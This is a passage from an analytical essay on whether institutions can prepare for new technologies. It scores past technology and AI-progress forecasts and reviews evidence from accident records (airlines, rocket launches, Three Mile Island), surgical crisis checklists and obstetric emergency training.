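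Some of the 81 predictions conflict with one another. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected a combat aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft. Forecasters disagreed in a similar way about electromagnetic guns. A list that includes opposing predictions is almost certain to get some right, but a planner in 1999 would have had to choose between them.

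The judges also had some stake in the answer. All ten worked for the US Army in technical leadership. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army's research laboratory and Perconti was its director, and the laboratory has reason to welcome evidence that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. That doesn't show that anyone marked generously, but outside judges would have been more convincing.

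The judges saw only forecasts that had been published with a date and enough detail, and that someone found two decades later. Kott and Perconti also didn't count the technologies their forecasters missed, which they suggest may be a far more serious limitation than the problems with judging. Suppose that 62 of the 81 predicted technologies arrived, along with 62 others that the forecasters had missed. The forecasts would still score about three in four, but they would have covered only half of the technologies the army had to face, and the other half could easily be more important for preparedness.

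Muehlhauser adds that Albright had no baseline for judging how much skill a correct forecast required, because nobody asked a group of informed people in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was. Many companies had already bought computers by then, for example, so predicting that more would do so did not require much skill.

### When it arrived

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. According to Kott and Perconti, the margin was 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years either way. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, despite their wider margins.

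The difference between the two tests explains a good part of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a certain missile for 2020 and an army had it by 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, because the missile existed by 2020. Fye et al. would count it as a failure, because their rule would allow a margin of about seven years and the missile did not appear between 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti's score is more useful to an official deciding whether a technology deserves any attention, and Fye et al.'s is more useful to one deciding when to sign a contract.

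Fye et al. tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates best. This suggests asking experts which events to expect, then using trend data, where it exists, to estimate the dates. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, so officials can't correct the dates by adding a few years to all of them.

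The essay *Timing Technology* describes the same weakness from an investor's point of view. It discusses a 1988 book about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose researchers foresaw much of everyday life in the 1990s and 2000s. Few of them got rich, because they were often several years too early and someone else later succeeded with the same idea. Engineers foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough for it. The essay relies on examples rather than a count, and it acknowledges that people remember successes and forget failures.

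Preparing too early usually does less harm to a public institution than to a start-up. A ministry that prepares ten years too soon wastes some money but doesn't go bankrupt, and a new legal power will probably still be in force when the technology arrives. Errors about timing do the most damage to preparations that expire, such as an extinguishing agent with a shelf life of five years.

### Forecasts of AI progress

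The largest scored comparison of experts and practised forecasters on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields and others were superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

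Four of the questions concerned tests of AI ability. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU covers exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems actually achieved.

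| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event given a probability of 9% should happen about one time in eleven, so no single row proves much. The four rows together look bad, especially for the superforecasters, but they aren't independent tests. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to be wrong about all four.

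Some of the surprise may also come from models having seen the test questions in advance. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that test questions often overlap with models' training data. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before. A forecaster could fairly say that such a model hadn't shown the ability she was trying to predict. That objection doesn't apply to the Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

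The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, and the median forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. So the forecasters weren't simply cautious about new technology. Information technology had been easy for Albright's and Kott and Perconti's forecasters to predict, but it wasn't for this group.

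Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Drawing a trend line takes little work, so an institution should probably do it before commissioning anything more elaborate, though it can do so only for things that somebody already measures.

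The tournament was also meant to help judge long-range warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, so the results gave officials little reason to take either the more worried or the less worried forecasters more seriously.

Other forecasters have overestimated how fast AI would progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become vastly more capable than people. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. If that pace held, a development predicted to take 24 months would take about 37. In the scenario, however, AI speeds up its own development, so one year's pace is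 a weak guide to the next year's.

The average hides how much closer the forecasters came on a test score than on AI's practical effect, where they were far off. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that one model had reached 80% by August and another 82% at the end of September. The AI Futures Project later conceded that its estimate of how much AI was speeding up real work in early 2025 had been too high, because it didn't yet know about a trial by the research group METR. In that trial, as Sarma and colleagues report, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

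Forecasts about AI are far from certain even one year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them itself a year later. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The 48% success rate reflects the choice of predictions as well as forecasting skill, because safer predictions would have come true more often.

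Longer-range forecasts are harder to grade because many are still open. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. Definitions of AGI vary, but Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. These are one writer's judgments, and predictions rated as on track may still turn out to be wrong.

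The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that in the first results, from November 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed much more about particular milestones. A quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

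People also disagree about how to summarise the panel's views. In February 2026 the institute published a wave of the survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in the dispute, but an official who reads only a forecast's headline may well miss the caveats.

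### What an accurate forecast told anyone to prepare

The table sorts the main results by the part of foresight that each one measured.

| Question | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Albright | About 45% of 100 innovations arrived by 2000 |
| Whether | Kott and Perconti | 76% or better for military technology by 2020 |
| Whether, within a year | State of AI Report | 48% of 69 predictions about AI came fully true |
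| When | Fye et al. | 38–39% success up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| When | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters expected AI progress to be slower |
| When | AI Futures Project | AI progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| What form the harm takes | None directly | No score |
| Which response works | None | No score |

The two empty rows matter a great deal for budgeting. An official can't use the 76% in the battery-fire calculation, which requires the chance that a forecast names the right form of harm, because Kott and Perconti measured the chance that a predicted technology would exist. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which could cause some of the worst harms a government has to prepare for.

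Still, a military forecast often comes close to describing the harm. Three sources in Kott and Perconti's study predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. An army that believed them might have bought the wrong kind of defense, but it would have known that it needed some way to detect and shoot down large numbers of small aircraft.

Forecasts of AI test scores are much less helpful in this respect. If an official in 2022 had been certain that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2025, she would have known that AI was about to get much better at mathematical reasoning. That would have been a good reason to pay attention, but she still wouldn't have known whether to hire cybersecurity staff, fund retraining or write rules for reporting accidents.

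Part of the problem is the delay between a capability and its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse: a system with some ability first exists, companies and the public start using it widely, and society changes measurably as a result. After American factories began adopting electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise. The delay may be shorter for AI because software can spread much faster than electric motors, but predicting when an AI system will first have an ability still isn't enough to predict when society will change as a result.

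For some dangers the gap hardly matters. If an AI model can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, officials should worry as soon as the model exists, even if its developer hasn't released it. A forecast of that ability would point fairly directly to certain tools, such as secure storage for the model and testing before release. Forecasts therefore seem most useful for preparation when they concern an ability that someone could misuse almost immediately.

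The clear miss in *Situational Awareness* was its prediction that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. If they had, a government could have controlled the most capable systems by supervising a few companies. If they remain strong, it also has to prepare for systems that no company can switch off. An official who was right about the speed of progress but wrong about the form it would take could therefore have prepared for the wrong situation.

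### Building scenarios from forecasts

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main methods for forecasting AGI and advised officials not to base their plans on a single date. Their report synthesises other people's work, and they disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.

Their first argument against relying on dates is that there is no record to check. AGI hasn't arrived by an agreed definition, so nobody can score forecasts of it as Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and like past forecasts that had already failed.

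The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In a similar survey a year earlier, the first median was 2060. An official who had planned around 2060 would have had 13 fewer years to prepare after a single update.

Sarma and colleagues do think forecasts contain useful information. Forecasts from several methods have moved towards earlier dates, and the researchers consider that direction more reliable than any particular year. They also rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals. This fits Fye et al.'s finding about quantitative methods, although more computing power doesn't guarantee more capable systems.

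They recommend using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners choose plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and be hard to handle, then develop options for each, without waiting for everyone to agree on the probability of a war. Officials would likewise prepare for a range of possible futures, including some in which AGI arrives very soon.

Planners who prepare for many scenarios depend less on a forecast's exact probability, but they still have to decide which scenarios are plausible. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A 5% cutoff would have excluded that scenario, but a 1% cutoff might have left planners with hundreds to consider. They can shorten the list by considering severity, since a 2% chance of losing control of a power grid deserves more attention than a 2% chance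 of a surprising exam result.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. Telling a minister that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help her much unless she also knows whether any of her options would change that chance. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance of a serious cyberattack with and without compulsory testing of new models. These estimates would come much closer to showing which response works. They would also be harder to score, because the minister can choose only one policy and nobody will observe what would have happened under the other.

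The review separates investments that are worthwhile on almost any AGI timeline, such as technical staff, tests of AI systems and ways of tracking their abilities, from those that depend on a particular one. The second group includes strict safety rules that assume AGI within a few years, and a decision to wait before helping displaced workers. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a late start could leave dangerous systems without safeguards, but that premature rules could favour large companies and delay useful products. If AGI arrives in the next few years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, even some investments in the first group may not be ready.

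The second group needs a way to change course. The review's examples of triggers for rethinking a plan include AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against acting automatically when such a trigger is met. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy very much.

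These two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger only obliges officials to meet and reconsider, but officials can then do both and still not act. A trigger that obliges them to act prevents this, but it requires them to specify the right action in advance, and the scored forecasts give very little reason to think they can.

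## What accident records show about learning from experience

Accident records are better evidence than scored forecasts of which response works, because they record actual harm across many organisations. If experience prepares organisations, those that have had accidents should have fewer later than similar ones that haven't. Most statistical studies find this pattern, but a standard method of testing for it can also produce it from random numbers.

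### How the studies measure learning

The idea comes from manufacturing, where the cost of making one more unit tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. Economists call the graph of this fall a learning curve. Suppose an airline has 20 accidents per million flights after its first million flights, and the rate falls by 20% each time its total flights double. The rate will be 16 per million after two million flights, 12.8 after four million and about 10.2 after eight million. The first doubling takes one million flights and lowers the rate by 4, while the second takes two million and lowers it by only 3.2.

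*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) shows that US airlines as a group have followed a curve of roughly this shape since the 1950s. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. Individual airlines' rates fell less regularly. Delta's stayed at around 11 until 1975, then fell to 1.6 by 1981–86. But the curve reflects better aircraft and stricter rules as well as experience.

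Researchers try to separate these influences with regression, a method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding others fixed. A typical study fits an equation like this to many organisations over many years:

later accident rate = a + b × (own past accidents) + c × (own past successes) + d × (other organisations' experience) + controls

The controls are other things that could affect the rate, such as the organisation's size and age. If *b* is −0.5, each past accident is associated with a later rate 0.5 lower, among organisations that are otherwise alike. Comparing *b* with *c* suggests whether organisations learn more from failures or successes, and *d* is meant to capture learning from others. Researchers infer learning from the fall in accidents that the controls don't explain, so if they omit a control, such as a better maintenance contractor, they can mistake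 its effect for learning.

### Failures and successes in rocket launches

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how organisations learn from success and from failure. They studied rocket launches because failures are fairly common and hard to mistake for successes. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which roughly one in eleven failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, but past successes did not bring a similar improvement.

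This may partly be an artefact of the method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts with no learning, so that each had a 1% chance of failing whatever had happened before. When they ran the usual regression on one such set, each past failure still appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points.

Sorting the attempts by how many failures came before them shows why. Each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in one failure, because the attempt after a failure belongs to the next group. The failure therefore always comes when the count of past successes is at its highest for the group, so the regression gives past successes a harmful effect. Because the overall failure rate is flat, the regression must offset this by giving past failures a protective effect. Running totals also drift upwards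 instead of varying around a stable average, which makes the usual tests give significant results far too often.

Bennett and Snyder then looked at American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The usual regression showed learning from patients' deaths, but only about half as much as it showed in random data built to resemble the transplant records. They also ran a simpler test of whether a death within a day of surgery changed the outcome of the next operation at the same centre. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die within a day, by about 0.7 percentage points on a base of just over 1%, though the margin of error was wide. Deaths further back among the previous ten operations made no clear difference.

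The simpler test also has weaknesses. A centre might take six months to change its procedures after a death, and it may have done ten more operations by then. Two deaths in a row could also share a cause, such as a temporary shortage of experienced staff. Bennett and Snyder didn't rerun the launch data and don't claim to have refuted Madsen and Desai, whose controls may have reduced the problem. Still, the well-known finding that organisations learn more from failures than from successes now looks much less secure.

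There is better evidence that launching rockets makes them more reliable. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, analysed 1,934 government launches from 1985 to 2024. They counted how often each rocket family had flown in the previous two years, including both successes and failures, which avoids both problems that Bennett and Snyder found. Doubling that number raised the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points. Since about 4% of launches failed, this would prevent around a third of failures.

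Su and colleagues found that the effect of experience was about the same when they modelled the choice of rocket along with its reliability. They did this because governments might buy more launches on rockets that were already reliable.

Yet *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail, and that the rate hasn't improved significantly in fifty years. Both results could be true if the lessons of experience stay largely with a particular rocket and the people who fly it. Su and colleagues left out the first launches of each new family, which are often test flights. An industry that keeps introducing new rockets keeps repeating the early launches, when failures are more common, so its average failure rate can stay flat while each rocket improves.

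### Why varied accidents may teach more

Haunschild and Sullivan asked whether the kind of accident matters as well as the number. They studied 310 American airlines, which had a total of 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, and an incident is a less serious event that affects or could affect safety.

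Two coders read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of an accident's causes by summing −*p* × ln(*p*) over the categories, where *p* is the share of the causes in each category. An accident with a single cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical failures and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical failure, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

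They then compared each airline's rate of accidents and incidents with how varied the causes of its events had been over the previous three years, giving the most recent year the most weight. They controlled for the airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its past events, and the total distance flown by the industry. The average rate was about 4 events per 100,000 departures. Airlines whose individual events had causes that were one standard deviation more varied (a typical difference between airlines) later had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The difference was 1.66 when they measured variety across all of an airline's events together.

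The number of past events mattered much less. Each additional past event was associated with only about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and that association became too small to distinguish from zero once the equation included variety across events.

An airline executive gave an example of how variety among accidents might help an airline learn from them. Within a year, one of his airline's pilots took off without de-icing, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the engine drive covers after a repair, so both engines lost oil in flight. The two accidents seemed unrelated, but the airline looked further and found that both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying to get the aircraft out on time. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might have blamed the pilots and looked no further.

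Airlines with a more varied record later had fewer pilot errors, which fits this explanation. But Haunschild and Sullivan couldn't tell whether the airlines had investigated more deeply or the pilots had learned more. Having had the same type of error before didn't generally protect an airline against it, except that accidents with only one cause did become rarer with repetition.

Other explanations are possible, such as that airlines that help investigators look more thoroughly may have more causes on record and also be safer for other reasons. Bennett and Snyder list this study among those with a similar equation, but its main result depends on variety over three years, so the problem of running totals probably affects it less. The results also mostly concern lesser harms. Fatal accidents happened only about once in three million flights, too rarely to analyse separately, so Haunschild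 and Sullivan combined them with events such as a flight attendant's injury in turbulence.

### Learning from other people's accidents

Airlines learned more when their past accidents had varied causes, but this was mainly true of airlines that flew only one or a few types of aircraft. At airlines with mixed fleets, accidents fell as the industry's total mileage grew, which might mean that these airlines were learning from other carriers. They probably had more staff to study others' accidents. But total mileage rises every year, and Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that the fall may also reflect better technology and new regulation.

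Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned more from their own operations and accidents when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from those of other railroads when it was far from that level. Dahlin and Baum suggest that managers near their target make small changes to familiar routines, while those further from it search more widely.

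This study also relates accident costs to accumulated operations and accidents, so Bennett and Snyder's warning applies to it. If the pattern is real, a regulator may find it hardest to interest a company in other companies' accidents when that company is satisfied with its own record.

In a later study of the same industry, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways of learning from accidents. A company can analyse its own accidents, copy what other companies did after theirs, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations about a particular accident, or follow rules that regulators base on patterns across the industry. Copying is the easiest to neglect. In 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on its Concordes, but investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had never made them.

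### Three Mile Island and shared reporting

The American nuclear industry had a similar failure before its worst accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. The operators cut back the emergency water supply because instrument readings made it look as if the reactor had too much water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and because the reactor was running at low power, it was not seriously damaged.

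Eighteen months later, in March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, but this time the reactor had been running near full power and it took them more than two hours to stop the leak. Part of the core melted. The same company had designed both reactors. Some of its engineers had warned colleagues about what happened at Davis-Besse, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

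Before the end of 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share this kind of information. Plants report their operating events to the institute, whose engineers look for those that could happen elsewhere and send recommendations to every plant. Inspection teams that include staff from other plants later check what each plant has done about the recommendations. These checks make it much harder for a plant to neglect lessons from elsewhere. The companies also had a strong reason to be open with each other, because another accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

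David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of unplanned outages at American nuclear plants fell after Three Mile Island. Unplanned outages are a useful measure because they happen far more often than core damage. They are also an imperfect measure, since shutting down can be the safe response to a fault, and an operator under pressure might avoid an outage by keeping the plant running. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from shared reporting, because the government tightened its rules in the same period and plants improved their control rooms and training. The accident's aftermath reached every American plant, which left no unaffected plants for comparison.

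The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island. He argued that some technologies are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody can predict, and so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. He called accidents in such systems "normal" and argued that experience cannot eliminate them all. But Three Mile Island is a weak example of an unpredictable accident, because operators at Davis-Besse had already experienced most of the same sequence of events. Reporting can prevent accidents that have precursors, but nobody knows in advance what share of accidents do.

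### How experience fades

Organisations also lose what they have learned. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, launch organisations kept 89% of the knowledge they had gained from a failure but only 34% of the knowledge from a success. If those rates held, about 56% of the knowledge from a failure and less than 1% from a success would remain after five years. The estimates come from the same kind of model that Bennett and Snyder criticised, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

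A plausible explanation for the difference is that after a failure, people look for the cause, write it down and change the procedures, and those records remain when the people leave. After a success, there is usually much less to write down.

Forgetting also affects ordinary production skills. Benkard (2000) found it in aircraft manufacturing, where a company that slows production can lose some of its earlier efficiency gains. Su and colleagues cite his work to explain why they counted launches from only the previous two years. A rocket team that flies every month can keep refreshing its skills, but an emergency team that has one serious event a decade can't. Even at the slower rate of loss, a team that retains 89% of its experience each year has only 31% left after ten years.

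Written records don't help if nobody consults them. The Space Review describes how the third launch of SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket failed because leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second shortly after they separated. Atlas and Thor rockets had the same problem about forty years earlier, but SpaceX was a new company with a new engine, and its engineers had not encountered it themselves.

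### Near misses

Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations learned little from near misses. Near misses are more common than accidents and do little damage, so they should help make up for the shortage of accidents to learn from. As strategy+business recounts, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during a launch in 2002. The mission succeeded, and NASA, the American space agency, made only a minimal investigation. The following year, foam came off in much the same way during another launch and led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

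March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, explain why near misses are hard to interpret. A near miss is evidence that disaster was close, but also that the system coped. An organisation that sees it mainly as evidence of coping becomes more confident after each near miss, even when it escaped by luck.

They advise organisations with few events to study each one in more detail, from several points of view, and to consider how it could have gone differently. According to Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen similarly suggests drawing lessons from smaller, less damaging mistakes, although his own research found that organisations are bad at this.

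Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose past incidents were more varied later had fewer incidents, even when the analysis excluded accidents. So people can apparently learn from events that did little harm. That analysis didn't test whether studying incidents also prevents accidents, which is what an institution relying on near misses would most want to know.

### Technologies with no accident record

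Haunschild and Sullivan had 2,710 observations, each covering one airline in one year. For 929 of them, they couldn't measure how varied the causes of past events were, because the airline had had no accidents or incidents in the previous three years. A new technology also starts with no past events to analyze, and its operators don't know which lesser events are warnings.

When serious accidents are rare, near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose a technology has 60 near misses a year and one serious accident for every 300 near misses, or about one accident every five years. If a new safety rule halved both rates, the change might take decades to show in the accident record, but near misses would fall from 60 to 30 within a year.

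This works only if the rule prevents the dangerous near misses as well as the harmless ones. For a new technology, nobody knows the ratio of near misses to accidents, or whether it will stay the same as the technology changes. If staff fear blame, the number of reported near misses can fall by half without any change in the danger.

Accidents in other industries are a less direct substitute, and none of these studies tested whether companies learn from them. The results within industries suggest that technical lessons may not transfer well. Airlines with simple fleets showed no clear benefit from the industry's accumulated experience, and each new rocket family seems to need its own launches. All these industries could also keep operating after their failures, so their records can't show how to learn about irreversible errors.

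Lessons about how organisations behave probably apply more widely than lessons about equipment. The relief valve at Three Mile Island matters only to people who run similar reactors, but operators in any industry may never hear about a near miss at another site. Pressure to keep to a schedule can rush a surgeon or a chemical engineer as easily as a pilot. An institution preparing for a new technology could therefore copy an existing reporting system before it has any accidents to report. It would have to decide who must report, who investigates, and who checks that others have acted, but it wouldn't need to predict which part will fail. The nuclear industry built its system only after a reactor had melted, two years after the report it most needed was written.

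## What trials and reviews show about rehearsal and ready-made tools

Randomised trials can separate the effect of practice from that of better equipment, which accident records rarely do. Some of the best trials on handling emergencies come from operating rooms, where a crisis such as a cardiac arrest happens fairly often across a large hospital but any one doctor or nurse rarely faces one.

### Checklists in simulated surgical crises

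*Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of crisis checklists whose results first appeared in 2013. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals handled 106 simulated crises, including massive bleeding, severe allergic reactions and air bubbles in the bloodstream. Each team had the checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Physicians watched the recordings and marked which life-saving steps each team had carried out, using a list of 47 steps that covered all the scenarios.

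Teams missed 23% of the steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the type of crisis, and the chance that teams learned or got tired during the day.

The same teams worked with and without the checklists, so the 17-point difference is what the checklists added. Training and experience had already got the teams to 77%. Everyone in the trial already knew how to restart a heart or give a drug, and nobody tested the checklists on people without those skills, so the two figures don't show that training is four or five times as valuable as a checklist.

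The trial also tested the checklists under favourable conditions, because the teams faced emergencies that the checklists were written for. In the battery-fire example, this is like testing a special extinguishing agent only on the type of battery it was made for. Two of the checklists were more general, though, and covered patients whose blood pressure or oxygen had dropped for no known reason. The trial also measured whether teams completed the steps rather than whether patients survived.

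Checklists did much less in a randomised trial with primary care teams, which rarely treat emergencies. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* found that three crisis checklists had no effect, except that patients in a coma from low blood sugar got enough glucose or glucagon sooner. Many teams had trouble with the equipment, and a reminder to give adrenaline doesn't help much if the doctor can't work the injector. Teams used the adrenaline auto-injector wrongly 76% of the time, and they had trouble finding the concentrated glucose in 18% of the low-sugar scenarios.

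Practice may have helped these teams more. Their median time to give the patient oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 seconds in the second. The two scenarios may have differed in difficulty, but by the second the teams had also learned where the oxygen was and how to connect it.

### From the simulator to the hospital

Even in the surgical trial, some participants started with a checklist and put it down during the crisis. In *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department*, one team opened the wrong checklist and took 161 seconds to switch to the right one. Teams also had to work out who should read the steps aloud, and whether to use the checklist at the first sign of trouble or only when they had run out of ideas.

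Gawande and colleagues therefore developed a two-hour training session and gave it to 362 clinicians at three sites. The share who felt comfortable reading out the steps rose from 64% to 91%. Six to nine months after two American sites put the checklists in their operating rooms, 83% of the staff who answered a survey knew about them, and 17% had been involved in a case where someone used them. Only 19% of staff replied, and those who had used the checklists were probably more likely to, so the true share of users may be lower.

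Some of the benefit came from preparing the checklists, because writing down what staff would need in a crisis made shortages obvious. While adapting the checklists, the American sites discovered missing equipment and faults in their procedures, and one set up a paging system that called the right people and equipment to the room with a single message. A hospital in a poorer country used the checklists to argue for emergency carts and training it lacked.

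The same project tested a checklist for a routine brain operation in which surgeons insert a tube to drain fluid. The checklist reminded teams to discuss keeping unnecessary people out of the room, to reduce infection. The share of operations in which they did so rose from 6% to 25%, which an audit of the checklist alone would have recorded as an improvement, but the number of people in the room didn't change.

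### Training for emergencies at birth

Maternity units are one of the few places where researchers can check whether rehearsal improves real outcomes, because a large unit delivers thousands of babies a year. In the early 2000s, Southmead Hospital in Bristol began training all its labour-ward staff together to handle emergencies. Draycott and colleagues (2006) compared births before and after the training started.

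*Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* reports that after training in emergency obstetric care, the number of babies with an Apgar score (a rating of a newborn's condition from 0 to 10) of 6 or less five minutes after birth fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000. Brain injuries from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6 per 10,000. Stillbirths didn't change, according to *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care*, but many happen before labour begins, when this training couldn't help.

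A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the training from that of any other changes in the same years, such as new senior staff or better monitoring. The numbers were also fairly small. Southmead had around 5,000 deliveries a year, according to *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, so the rates imply roughly 14 brain injuries a year before the training and 7 after. The halving is impressive, but a few more or fewer injuries would change it noticeably.

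Later results from other hospitals are mixed. Training the professions together on the labour ward has usually helped, according to *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of the package that grew out of the Bristol course. But in some places it made no difference, and in a few, outcomes got worse after it began. *Implementation of a three-pillar training intervention to improve maternal and neonatal healthcare* compared births in one urban area of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, before a training programme, and in 2020, after it. About 5% of babies had low Apgar scores in each year. That comparison can't isolate the effect of training either, particularly because 2020 was the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

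Researchers in Scotland designed a randomised trial to test whether PROMPT training works. The protocol, *THISTLE*, says that earlier evidence was observational and came mostly from single hospitals. All the maternity units in the trial would eventually get the training, but their start dates would be assigned at random, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained units over the same period.

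The results, published in 2020, showed no clear effect on low Apgar scores. Using the randomly assigned start dates, the researchers found that the odds of a low score were about a fifth lower after training, a difference that could be due to chance. They found no improvement when they used the units' actual start dates. Two of the twelve units never ran the training, and its content varied widely among the rest.

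So the Scottish trial is better evidence of what happens when a health service asks many hospitals to rehearse than of whether good rehearsal works. An official would usually be funding a programme of that kind. In Bristol, enthusiasts ran their own course in their own hospital, so their results may be close to the best a national programme could expect.

### Exercises and the real events that followed

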